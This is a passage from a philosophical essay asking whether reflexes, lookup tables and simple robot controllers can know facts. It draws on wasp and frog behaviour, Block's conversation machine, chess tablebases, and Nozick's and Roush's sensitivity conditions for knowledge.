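Oi and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on what the mother learns inside the burrow. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because they did not vary the burrows' contents. A wasp with a fixed rule of inspecting first and accepting food afterwards would behave the same way. Baerends and his wife had varied the contents decades earlier. Keijzer reports that they gave *Ammophila* wasps plaster nests in which they could change the number of caterpillars. The mothers adjusted how much food they brought based on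 what they had found, and the effect of a single inspection could last into the next day.

Baerends could send these same wasps back into their burrows up to twenty times by moving a caterpillar. One animal can therefore pull in prey in a rather rigid way but decide flexibly how much to bring. It makes more sense to ask what each of the wasp's responses depends on than whether the wasp as a whole is a mechanism or a knower.

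### Tadpoles on a frog's back

The South American poison frog *Allobates femoralis* is a clearer case of a rigid response. Parents carry their tadpoles from the clutch on land to a pool of water. *Induced parental care in a poison frog*, a cross-fostering experiment, reports that the presence of tadpoles on the back is enough to start a stereotyped sequence in which the frog orients itself, travels quickly in a definite direction, inspects a pool, deposits the tadpoles and returns home. The exact cue is still uncertain, though the researchers suspect touch.

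An experimenter can cue a frog to make a long, well-directed journey by placing foster tadpoles on its back. Only the start of this sequence resembles a reflex, because the frog has to recall where the pools are to reach one. The study links this recall to long-term spatial memory.

The frog has made a mistake if its response concerns its own offspring, but not if it concerns the presence of tadpoles that need water, since the foster tadpoles do need it. A related study, *Sex-specific offspring discrimination reflects respective risks and costs of misdirected care in a poison frog*, found that females were accurate about the location of clutches but did not tell them apart by their features. The researchers speculate that clutches vary too little for direct recognition. Location is therefore a proxy for parentage, as the lamp is for the open door, and it works well enough as long as nobody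 swaps the clutches.

### What "hardwired" can mean

People who call a response hardwired may mean that it depends on a present stimulus, that experience cannot revise it, or that natural selection shaped it to fit some fact. A response can have one of these features without the others.

The cricket test examines whether a response depends on a present stimulus. *Case Study*, an NC State University teaching page on digger wasps, describes a species that pulls its prey in only when it sees the prey within reach of the entrance. Brockmann's results fit that description in one respect, because the wasps always drew the prey in when she finally left it in its normal place. Some built-in responses depend less on the stimulus once they have begun. In a 1938 study, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with her bill. If someone removes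 the egg partway through, she may continue the movement to the nest with nothing under her bill.

Whether experience can revise a response is a separate matter. In *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee*, Gallo and Chittka (2018) conclude that bees are born with only a rough template for building honeycomb and have to learn the details, though the behaviour looks purely instinctive. The paper describes bees that researchers reared in round plastic cells, away from any normal comb. These bees later built hexagonal cells, so they did not need to learn the basic shape, but the cells varied a lot in size and had irregular bases. If a fixed reflex is one that experience cannot revise, the wasps in Fabre's second colony did not have one either, since they changed their behaviour after a few trials.

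Whether selection has shaped a response depends on the response's history, not on how it works now. Suppose a mutation makes an insect freeze whenever it sees red. The response is inborn, depends on a stimulus and cannot change, but selection has not fitted it to anything. If red flowers later turn out to shelter a predator, freezing may save the insect, but its first success will be a coincidence. If insects that froze then left more surviving offspring for many generations, the same response would exist because of the predator.

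The lamp-follower responds only to the lamp, and nothing that happens during a delivery can change its rule. An engineer may have connected the lamp to the wheels because the lamp usually marks the open door, or a technician may have connected the wrong cable. Either way, the robot would have the same policy and the same 90% success rate, so an action-based definition treats the two cases alike.

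### Does a reflex track more than its stimulus?

The argument that it does not can be put in terms of probability. Suppose the lamp points left. The lamp-follower then drives left whichever door is open:

P(drives left | lamp left, left door open) = P(drives left | lamp left, right door open) = 1.

For a given lamp state, the robot does the same thing whatever the state of the door. On this view, the robot tracks only the lamp, and the building keeps the lamp and the doors correlated.

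But the lamp-following robot's behaviour does vary with the door when the lamp can vary too. It drives left in 90% of deliveries when the left door is open and in 10% when the right door is open. Mutual information measures this dependence. Identifying which of two equally likely doors is open takes one bit of information. The lamp-follower's action carries about 0.53 bits about the door, the always-left controller's carries none, and the sound-follower's carries one bit.

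The argument from the fixed lamp would also count against ordinary perception. A woman who sees that a door is open depends on the light that reaches her eyes. If that light and everything else she senses stayed the same, she would believe the door was open whether or not it was. By the same reasoning, she would track only the light. Every system that learns about distant things does so through something nearer, so dependence on an intermediate signal can't be what disqualifies a reflex.

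A better way to distinguish the two is by what each can do when the intermediate signal is wrong. The woman can walk up to the door, push it, or notice that other people are walking into the glass. The lamp-follower's microphone registers where the sound is coming from, but the sound doesn't affect its wheels, so in World 4 it drives to the closed door even though the microphone has registered the correct direction.

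### Dretske, Millikan and Sterelny on simple detectors

Philosophers who try to explain thought in natural terms have worked out when a simple detector is about something beyond its immediate stimulus. Fred Dretske started from indication, the relation between a compass needle and magnetic north. According to a summary of his view from a philosophy course at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, even a compass is about magnetic north in a weak sense, because the two are causally related. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske added that an indicator becomes a representation only if some process recruits it, because of what it indicates, to control movement.

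In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. When the lamp points left, the probability that the left door is open is only 0.9. By this standard, the lamp-follower's internal state carries information about the lamp but not the information that the left door is open. The sound-follower's state does carry that information, as long as the sound cannot come from anywhere else.

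He also thought that a state explains behaviour as a belief does only if it was recruited through the individual's own learning. He argued that selection may explain why there are wasps with a certain wiring, but not why a particular wasp has it. Ramsey's chicken fits this account, since it learned to avoid the caterpillars from its own unpleasant experiences. A chick that hatched with the same aversion would act the same way and miss the same harmless meals, but it would not have the kind of belief that interested Dretske. Other philosophers reject the distinction between learning and selection, since selection also keeps what has worked and discards what has not. Their objection seems strong when two chicks differ only in how they came by the same wiring, and an action-based definition gives no reason to treat them differently.

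On Ruth Millikan's theory, a reflex can involve a representation that is true or false. In a 1995 essay she described "pushmi-pullyu" representations, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books, which both state how things are and direct what to do. When a frog sees a small dark thing move and snaps at it, a state in its nervous system means roughly both "food there" and "snap there". The state is about food, not just small dark things, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive by catching food. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet instead, the state is false.

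One can extend Millikan's account to the lamp-follower if an engineer wired it to reach open doors. Its state when the lamp points left would then both mean that the left door is open and direct the wheels there. That state would be true in World 1 and false in World 4, and it would keep its meaning even if it were wrong in one delivery out of ten. The robot with the misconnected cable would have no such state, even though it drives identically.

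Millikan's theory lets a defender of the action-based definition say which fact a reflex is about, which Flint's wording did not. It doesn't follow that the reflex knows the fact. Millikan accepted the popular version of the *Sphex* story, and wrote in a passage Keijzer quotes that the wasp seems "not to understand the purpose of its own activity". A representation can be true and useful without such understanding. Anyone who holds that knowledge is just true, useful representation will have to say that the frog knows there is food whenever it snaps at a real fly.

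In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny distinguishes detection, in which a single cue triggers a response, from robust tracking, in which an animal can use several cues to keep track of the same thing. Detection works well when the cue is reliable, but it is risky around predators, parasites and competitors, which can gain by hiding or faking the cue. An animal that uses several cues is harder to fool. Sterelny also distinguishes tracking from the ability to use what one has registered for many different actions instead of one.

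In 1990 he wrote that the wasp *Sphex* "has a single, invariable behaviour pattern", which Keijzer's review shows to be false. His later distinction doesn't depend on the wasp. It classifies the lamp-follower as a detector, since the robot responds to one cue in one way and has no other use for that cue.

The sound-follower is also a detector, and the more troublesome case. Dretske's strict standard for information doesn't exclude it, and a second cue would not have improved any of its deliveries. It makes no mistakes in the four worlds, so anyone who denies that it knows which door is open has to appeal to something else, such as its history, its wiring, or a delivery in which the sound comes from somewhere else.

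## Success by lookup table

Unlike the sound-follower, the complete table in the delivery-robot example responds to both the lamp and the sound. Both reach the open door in all four worlds. But the table only finds the row that matches its observation and performs the action in that row, which hardly looks like knowing anything about doors.

### Any finite policy can take the form of a table

Let O be the set of observations a system can receive and A the set of actions it can take. A lookup table is a list of pairs (o, a), with o from O and a from A, in which no observation appears twice. It is complete if every observation in O appears. A system with a lookup-table policy looks up its current observation and performs the action paired with it. The system never combines pairs, and an engineer can change the action in one pair without affecting what the system does for any other observation.

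A lookup table can reproduce any policy π over a finite set of observations by listing the pair (o, π(o)) for each observation o. If the original system remembers earlier observations, each row has to contain a whole history instead of a single observation. With n possible observations at each step, there are n^T histories of T steps, still a finite number. If the original system sometimes acts at random, the rows can contain the probability of each action.

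An engineer could turn the planning controller into a lookup table by presenting it with each of the four observations, recording where it drives, and loading the record into a second robot. That record is the complete table, so the two controllers make the same deliveries in all four worlds.

The difficulty with a lookup table is its size. A table for k yes-or-no cues needs 2^k rows, which is 4 for the robot's two signals, 1,024 for 10 cues and about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100. With 100 cues, a program can follow the rule "go left if more than half of the cues point left, and otherwise go right" by counting to 100 at most, but the equivalent table still needs every row.

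Most tables have no such short equivalent. Ten yes-or-no cues can occur in 1,024 combinations, so with two possible actions there are 2^1,024 complete tables. There are fewer than 2^1,000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so these programs can reproduce fewer than one in 16 million of the tables. A small device that responds correctly to a large number of cue combinations must therefore be using some regularity in how the cues relate to the right action.

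### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an enormous lookup table to argue that equal behaviour does not guarantee equal intelligence. His target was an improved version of the Turing Test. In the original test, a judge converses by teletype and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block removed the judge from the definition because judges can be gullible or prejudiced. In his version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The definition refers to capacity so that it includes intelligent people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid.

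Block's machine meets this definition for conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time. A large team of programmers records every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

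According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although nothing it says or would say reveals this. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He accepts that Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that some kinds of processing, such as his machine's, rule intelligence out.

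Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, so his reasoning does not imply that every machine has only the intelligence of its programmers. When the string machine prints a clever pun, however, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else whispers to him. Whether this is a real alternative to Block's view depends on what counts as behaviour. If behaviour includes where the words came from, Ben-Yami can say that the machine behaves differently from a person. But a transcript would not show that difference, and an action-based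 definition of knowledge is based only on the equivalent of a transcript.

### What changes when the question is about knowledge

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which is a general feature of a system. Knowledge can concern a single fact and may take very little thought. A child who has memorized that seven eights are fifty-six knows it, even if she only recalls an entry in a list. Conversely, Block points out that an intelligent castaway may know nothing about the last twenty-five years. So even if searching a huge memory by simple means is incompatible with intelligence, it may be compatible with knowledge.

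Block's machine also needs changes before it can serve as a counterexample about knowledge. Its answers are sensible, but many are false. For example, when asked about its childhood, it describes Aunt Bertha's. The programmers would have to record true answers instead. Even then, an answer that names the current prime minister would become false once someone else took office, and the machine would go on printing it.

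The robot's table doesn't go out of date in this way, because its rows only pair signals with actions and the sensors supply new signals for each delivery. Its builders knew how the signals relate to the doors, and the table depends on that general fact. Nobody could have written down in advance that the left door would be open today, but the table and sensors together let the robot respond to that particular fact.

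Block also mentions a person who has memorized replies in Chinese but understands only English. If someone asks her in Chinese where the station is, she may give the right answer without knowing where it is. Her reply succeeds if her goal is to answer correctly, but she couldn't use it to catch a train. The robot, by contrast, does use its row to reach the door. Block's case is therefore more convincing for facts a system only states than for facts it acts on.

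### Does it matter that the machine could not exist?

Block roughly calculates his machine's size. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe.

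Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a single conceivable exception refutes it. He adds that the machine may even be physically possible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. One could also shrink the task by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by storing the strings as a branching tree, so that conversations with the same opening share one copy of it.

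The size of the machine is still relevant as evidence. The memory it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no such table could fit in the observable universe. If a program that does fit can converse equally well, the natural explanation for how it manages with so little memory is that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. An actual program's behaviour and size together therefore let us draw conclusions about how it works that its behaviour alone would not.

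Block discusses Daniel Dennett's proposal to add such a condition to the definition itself, making intelligence the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. The amended definition is also ambiguous. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may fail, since our own methods may only postpone it. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, an economical version of the table might pass. Oddly, the definition also implies that one of two programs with identical behaviour might be intelligent just because it needs less memory.

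None of this helps a defender of the action-based definition of knowledge. Block's table has to be enormous because a conversation can develop in so many ways, but a complete table for finding the open door needs only four rows. If a complete table can be a counterexample, then one this small is enough.

### Complete tables for chess endings

Complete tables also exist for problems that people find very hard. An endgame tablebase records the result of every chess position with a certain small number of pieces, assuming best play by both sides. *Op1*, an article on the free chess site Lichess, explains that programs generate these tables by working backwards from checkmates or known wins.

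To find White's wins, the program first marks every position in which Black is checkmated. It then marks the positions from which White can move into one of those, and next the positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a marked position. It repeats these two steps, each one half-move further from mate, until it finds no more positions to mark. It then does the same for Black's wins, and any positions still unmarked are draws. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables before it can complete a larger one.

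Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece set in 2018 after five months of work. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A computer that uses it never lets a win become a draw or a draw become a loss, even under the rule that a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The computer may not take the quickest route to checkmate, because the table measures the distance to the next winning capture, winning pawn move or mate. In one position, if the players ignore the fifty-move rule, White needs 1,034 half-moves to force a winning capture.

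The tablebase differs slightly from a pure lookup-table policy because it stores results instead of moves. The computer therefore has to look up the position that each legal move would lead to and compare the results to choose a move. The tablebase also uses only about 0.35 bits per position, less than a yes-or-no answer would normally take. This compression relies on patterns in the results, so a real table can combine a list with rules.

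Lichess now also offers a partial eight-piece table, though it does not expect a full set soon. The partial table covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path along a file. It holds 5.0 × 10^14 positions and takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but they include about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach. The robot's partial table likewise has only two of the four rows, but they cover 90% of deliveries.

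### The table, its builders or nobody

Block credited the machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers, and one might likewise say that only a table's builders know anything. His example is Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but every move comes from the grandmasters. It is natural to say that they know which moves are good and that Jones, at most, knows whom to copy.

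Guo and de Man provided a program and the rules of chess, and the program worked out the tablebases' results without help from grandmasters. Reading the seven-piece set at one entry per second would take about 13 million years, so its builders can't have known most of what is in it. The same is true of the eight-piece table, which shows a win for White in a position from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw. The builders knew a method for finding such results, which is different from knowing the results.

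The delivery robot's builders don't know which door is open on a given morning either, because no signal from the doors reaches them. Block similarly notes that his programmers never hear the interrogator's questions, and he uses this to distinguish his machine from a two-way radio.

A table need not have a builder. In a footnote, Block imagines his machine coming into existence through a cosmic accident, and says it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as elementary. The robot's four-row table could more easily arise by chance. Someone who filled in the rows by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. That would be luck in acquiring the table, like Charlie's luck in picking the good repair manual, but it would not make each later delivery lucky, because the robot would reach the open door in all four worlds.

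Alternatively, one might say that nobody knows, and that the table merely carries information. This seems right for a list in a drawer, which is like the ship's map before anybody reads it. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* proposed, roughly, that an object contains knowledge of a fact for an agent to the extent that the agent can adjust its behaviour to the fact by observing the object instead of the fact. On this definition, an object contains less knowledge for an agent if it takes a lot of work to use. Ten thousand hours of film shot from ships may be enough to determine the shape of a coastline, but a navigator can't steer by it until someone has extracted the shape.

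In chess, the rules and the position already determine the result, so in Dretske's sense the position carries that information whether or not anyone has built a tablebase. A tablebase is useful because it makes the result available without hours of calculation, and describing it only as carrying information leaves this out.

A robot in operation registers the signals, selects the matching row and drives to the open door. It has the relevant information and uses it, so the description also doesn't fit this robot. The robot seems to meet the action-based definition, and the remaining possibility is that the robot with its table does know which door is open.

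A good argument for this conclusion is that the planning controller could become a lookup table without losing its knowledge. Suppose it saves the answer whenever it plans a route, and reuses that answer when the same signals recur. Once it has met all four combinations, it never plans again. It would be odd to say that it knew on Monday which door was open, when it worked out the answer, but not on Friday, when it remembered the answer. People still know the answer to a sum after they learn it by heart and stop working it out.

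However, the planner can use its conclusion for more than one purpose. If the robot's owner wanted it to avoid the open door because of a draught, the planner could combine the same conclusion with the new goal, while the table would need new rows. In the planner, Worlds 1 and 3 produce the same internal state, which represents the left door being open. In the table, they select separate rows that happen to contain the same action, and no state before the action itself corresponds to the door. Someone who thinks knowledge requires a reusable state of this kind has a reason to deny that the table has knowledge, but that reason concerns what the robot could do with other goals, and no delivery would reveal the difference.

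### Information as a constraint on action

John Wentworth's example of the medieval smith, from the comments on Flint's post, belongs to a model that makes it clearer in what sense the table could be said to have knowledge. Economists usually describe an agent as choosing an action based on its information. In Wentworth's model, the agent chooses an action for every world in advance, and lack of information constrains that choice, just as a limited budget does, or a limit on how many ploughs the smith can make from a unit of iron. In the notation of the delivery-robot example, if the agent cannot tell two worlds w and v apart, then o(w) = o(v), so π(o(w)) = π(o(v)).

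The constraint divides the worlds into groups, and an agent must act the same way in every world within a group. The robot has two actions, so an agent with g groups has 2^g possible policies. Choosing the door that is open more often in each group gives the highest success rate.

| What the controller can tell apart | Groups of worlds | Available policies | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2 | 50% |
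| The lamp's direction | {1, 4}, {2, 3} | 4 | 90% |
| The partial table's two rows, and everything else | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | 8 | 95% |
| The sound's direction | {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 4 | 100% |
| Lamp and sound together | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 16 | 100% |

This explains the partial table's 95%. Its fallback makes it do the same thing in Worlds 3 and 4, where different doors are open, so it has to fail in one of them. The table also shows that more distinctions aren't always useful. Sound alone gives only two groups, but they are exactly the worlds where the left door is open and the worlds where the right door is open.

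The complete table can treat all four worlds differently. Its rows send the robot left in Worlds 1 and 3 and right in Worlds 2 and 4, which is the distinction the task requires. Wentworth's model therefore credits the table with every distinction its rows make, just as it credits the planner, and ignores how either controller finds its action. The model can hardly treat the two differently, because it represents every agent, including people, as choosing an action for every world in advance, which amounts to filling in a lookup table.

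The model separates having a distinction from using it well. Under the model, a robot that always drives to the wrong door has the information about which door is open but a bad policy, whereas under an action-based definition it doesn't know which door is open.

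## Sensitivity and whether the action would change with the fact

In World 1, every controller sends the robot to the left door. If the right door had been open instead, the complete table would have sent the robot right, but always-left would still have sent it left, to a closed door. An action-based definition can distinguish these two controllers by requiring that the system would have acted differently if the fact had been different.

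### Nozick's four conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gives four conditions for a person S to know that p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

B(p) means "S believes that p", ¬ means "not", and p □→ q means "if p were true, q would be true". The third condition is ¬p □→ ¬B(p), and the fourth is p □→ B(p). Philosophers now call the third sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Nozick said that a belief that meets both tracks the truth.

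Roughly, a □→ conditional is true if its second part holds in all the nearest worlds where its first part holds. A woman sees a pen on her desk and believes it is there. If the pen were not there, it would be in a drawer, and she would see an empty desk and not believe the pen was on it. Her belief is therefore sensitive. She would also believe the pen was there if a demon were deceiving her, but that world is too distant to affect whether the conditional is true.

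Nozick meant the fourth condition to cover nearby worlds in which p is true, so it requires more than that p is actually true and S actually believes it. He needed it to exclude the case of a man floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain to make him believe he is floating in a tank. The man's belief is true, and it meets the third condition because he wouldn't have it outside the tank. But the operators could just as well have given him the opposite belief, so his belief fails the fourth condition and he doesn't know where he is.

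*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann 2008) points out that Fred Dretske had published a very similar account in 1970 and 1971. Dretske's 1971 version concerns a person's reasons instead of her belief. On this version, she knows that p only if she has a reason for believing it that she would not have had unless p were true.

Nozick amended his conditions because of a case about a grandmother. She sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill or dead, the family would spare her by telling her that he was well, so she would believe it anyway. Her belief fails the third condition, yet she can obviously know that he is well by looking at him. Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. In Baumann's formulation, the third condition becomes:

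(¬p and S relies on method M to find out about p) □→ M does not lead S to believe p.

The grandmother's method is to look at her grandson. If he were ill and she looked, she would see that he was ill, so what the family would have told her no longer matters.

### From belief to action

A robot that drives according to a four-row list may have no beliefs, so for the robot the condition has to concern what it does. Suppose that a system does *a* by method M, and that *a* suits its goal because F is the case. The system's action is sensitive to F if:

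(¬F and the system uses M to choose) □→ the system does not do *a*.

For the robot in World 1, F is the fact that the left door is open, and *a* is driving left.

Nozick made a similar translation for morally right action, in a chapter on free will. According to *Phil. 169* (2019), the notes for a Harvard course on his book, an action tracks rightness only if the agent would not have done it if it had not been permitted, and would have done it if it had been mandatory. The agent's motive takes the place of the method. Nozick used two terms, "permitted" and "mandatory", because several actions may be right at once. Someone who gives to one of two equally good charities might easily have given to the other, and this does not count against her. The simpler condition is enough for the robot because exactly one door is open at any time. If both could be open, the same problem would arise.

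Morton, in *accomplishing accomplishment*, compares knowledge to accomplishment, by which he means getting what one wants through one's own efforts. A person who knows that p does not believe it in the nearest worlds where p is false, and if a person accomplishes p, then p does not come about in the nearest worlds where that person does not intend it. A golfer who sinks a long putt in fading light has accomplished it if his skill at judging distance and adjusting his swing put the ball in the hole, but not if he just got lucky.

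Sensitivity requires the action to depend on the fact, and Morton's condition for accomplishment requires the result to depend on the intention. A successful delivery needs both, since where the robot drives has to depend on which door is open, and whether the parcel arrives has to depend on where the robot drives. When the robot with the planning controller loses a wheel, only the second connection breaks, so this bad luck is no reason to deny that the controller knew which door was open.

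### Which robots pass

A controller's sensitivity in World 1 depends on where it would drive in the nearest world where the right door is open. That world is either World 2, where the lamp has moved with the door, or World 4, where the lamp still points left.

| Controller | Drives in World 2 | Drives in World 4 | Sensitive in World 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | left | left | no |
| Lamp-follower | right | left | only if World 2 is nearer |
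| Partial table | right | left | only if World 2 is nearer |
| Sound-follower | right | right | yes |
| Complete table | right | right | yes |
| Inference and planning | right | right | yes |

The description of the robot doesn't settle whether World 2 or World 4 is nearer to World 1. World 4 has fewer differences from World 1, since its lamp points the same way. But if a single mechanism opens the door and turns the lamp, World 4 requires an additional fault, so World 2 is nearer. If a porter sets the lamp the night before and somebody changes the door in the morning, the lamp would have stayed as it was, so World 4 is nearer. Two identical lamp-followers could therefore differ in sensitivity because of the buildings they work in. If the two worlds are equally near, the lamp-follower fails the sensitivity condition, because the conditional has to hold in all the nearest worlds.

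Always-left fails the sensitivity test in any building, even the one where a caretaker has bolted the right door shut and its success is not lucky on Pritchard's account. Sensitivity depends on what always-left would do in the nearest world where the right door is open, however distant that world is, and there it would still drive to the closed left door.

With the partial table, whether the robot's action is sensitive depends on what counts as its method. In World 3, the table has no row for the robot's observation, and the robot reaches the left door only because its fallback is to go left. If the right door had been open and the lamp had still pointed right, the robot would have been in World 2, for which the table has a row, and it would have driven right. So if its method is using the table as a whole, the lucky fallback is sensitive. If its method is the fallback alone, the relevant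 world is World 4, where it uses the fallback and the right door is open, and there it fails. The second description gives the better answer, but Nozick's condition doesn't require it.

A cue can also stop varying with the fact after working well for years. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and from then on always shows no wind. If the system repeats that reading on a calm day, its answer is correct but not sensitive, because it would have given the same answer in a gale. A better system that learns of the fault would rely on how often it is windy in general or on what the other measurements suggest about the wind. Only the other measurements can make its answer sensitive. If they reveal nothing about the wind, relying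 on the general frequency may be the best it can do, but its answer would still be the same whatever the wind was doing.

Sensitivity does not exclude the sound-follower, because the sound always comes from the open door. A blink is also sensitive, since the eyelid would not close if nothing brushed the lashes. The poison frog's trip to a pool is sensitive to whether there are tadpoles on its back, but not to whether they are its own, since it also carries foster tadpoles. Sensitivity therefore helps identify which fact a reflex responds to, but it does not distinguish a reflex from knowledge.

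The fourth condition does not exclude the sound-follower either, since it drives left whenever the left door is open. Always-left meets the condition too. The lamp-follower fails it in World 1 if World 3 is close, because the left door is also open in World 3 but the lamp sends the robot right.

### Probabilities instead of nearest worlds

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaces the two conditionals with probabilities. A true belief in p tracks p if

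P(¬B(p) | ¬p) > s and P(B(p) | p) > t,

where s and t are thresholds close to 1. They depend on how costly each kind of error is to whoever is judging whether the person knows. All the ways in which p could be false count, in proportion to their probability, so there is no need to find the nearest one.

Roush argues that nearness to the actual world is the wrong standard in any case. A tiny cosmic ray might vaporize the tree in front of you, stop in its place and happen to look just like a tree. Physically, that world would differ from the actual one much less than a world where landscapers had dug up the tree and hauled it away. Yet only the landscapers matter to whether you know that there is a tree, because the cosmic ray is so improbable.

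For the robot, we can replace "believes that the left door is open" with "drives left". Always-left scores 0 on the first probability and 1 on the second, since it drives left whichever door is open. The lamp-follower scores 0.9 on both. The partial table scores 0.9 and 1, and the other controllers score 1 on both. The lamp-follower tracks the open door if the thresholds are 0.85, but not if they are 0.95. The lower threshold might be acceptable to someone posting a birthday card but not to a hospital sending blood.

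This brings back the problem of choosing a pass mark, but two scores are more informative than a single success rate. If the left door were open on 99 days out of 100, always-left would succeed 99% of the time, yet its first score would still be 0. If the right door could never be open, however, that score would be undefined, because there would be no cases to take a proportion of. Nozick's conditional can still be evaluated for the caretaker's bolted door, provided the door is open in some more distant possible world.

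### Facts that could not have been otherwise

Seven times eight is fifty-six in every possible world, so there is no world in which to check what a child would believe if it were not. On the usual account, a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Any belief in a truth of arithmetic therefore counts as sensitive, even if the person chose it by tossing a coin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick accepted that sensitivity applies only to truths that could have been false.

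Chess endings have the same problem, because the rules and the position determine the result. Suppose a program prints "White wins" for every position, which is the chess equivalent of always-left. Whenever White has a forced win, the program's answer passes the third condition, as the tablebase's does, because the result could not have been different. The fourth condition excludes the person with the coin, who might easily have had the other belief, but it does not exclude this program, which would print the same words in any case.

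Roush's probabilities don't solve this, because one cannot condition on a logical truth being false. For logical truths she therefore considers how a person's beliefs respond to one another. Someone who knows that q implies p will probably believe p if she believes q, and will probably not believe q if she does not believe p. This doesn't require being able to prove the implication, which Roush regards as an advantage because few people could prove the simple implications they know.

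One could extend this idea to chess by checking whether a program's answers for different positions are consistent with each other under the rules. If White is to move and has a forced win, at least one move must lead to another position that White can win. A tablebase meets this requirement because its builders calculated it that way. The program that always prints "White wins" also meets it, but contradicts the rules by giving the same answer when Black has just checkmated White. This test distinguishes the two programs by their answers to many questions, whereas Nozick's condition concerns one fact at a time.

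### Knowing one thing but not what follows from it

Sensitivity conflicts with closure, the seemingly obvious principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, is in a position to know the second. Nozick showed this with his own situation. On his account, he knew that he was sitting in a chair in Jerusalem, because if he had not been, he would have been standing up or in a nearby town and would have noticed. It follows that he was not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while scientists gave him the experience of sitting in Jerusalem. But by the same account he did not know that he was not in the tank, because he would still have believed this if he had been in it. He concluded that closure is false.

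Dretske had already rejected closure in 1970, using the example of a zoo visitor who sees zebras but cannot rule out that they are cleverly disguised mules. In World 1 the planning controller knows, by this standard, that the left door is open. If that door is open, it cannot be that the right door is open and a hidden loudspeaker is playing the sound from the left. But the robot would still drive left if that were the case, so by the same standard the controller does not know that it isn't.

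The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives such pairs of verdicts as the main reason most epistemologists now reject sensitivity. It also describes a case of Saul Kripke's without any outlandish deception. Henry is driving through a county full of fake barns. The fakes are all green, and the real barns are all red. He looks at a red barn. If there had been no red barn there, he would not have believed there was one, so that belief is sensitive. But if there had been no barn there at all, there might have been a green fake, and he would have believed it was a barn. He therefore meets the condition for knowing that there is a red barn, but not for knowing that there is a barn.

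A defender of an action-based definition may find the first kind of case less troubling than Kripke's. Looking for a hidden loudspeaker is a different action from driving left, and nothing the planner does depends on whether there is a loudspeaker, so it isn't so strange to deny that the planner knows there isn't one. In Kripke's case, the traveller makes only one turn, off the road to shelter in the red barn. It is hard to accept that this turn is sensitive to there being a red barn but not to there being a barn, as the condition implies.

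Roush replies by making tracking sufficient but not necessary for knowledge. A person can also know p by inferring it from something she tracks. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, objected that an earlier version, which let a person keep inferring from whatever she already knew, made knowledge much too easy. In her 2012 version, Roush limits the number of steps to keep the risk of error bounded. With every threshold at 0.95, she calculates that the sensitivity of the conclusion is above 0.90 after one step, about 0.86 after two and about 0.81 after three.

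Roush's calculation assumes that a person is at least as likely to give up the premise when the conclusion is false as when the premise is false. The loudspeaker case is an exception. Suppose the right door is open in 1,000 deliveries and a loudspeaker misleads the planner in one of them. The planner avoids the left door in the other 999, so it tracks the left door's being open very well. But in the one delivery with a loudspeaker, it acts as if there were none, so its sensitivity to the absence of a loudspeaker is zero. Averaging over all the cases in which the premise is false hides the rare case that matters for the conclusion. She later set out a further condition on her result in a 2017 paper.

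### The bag in the rubbish chute

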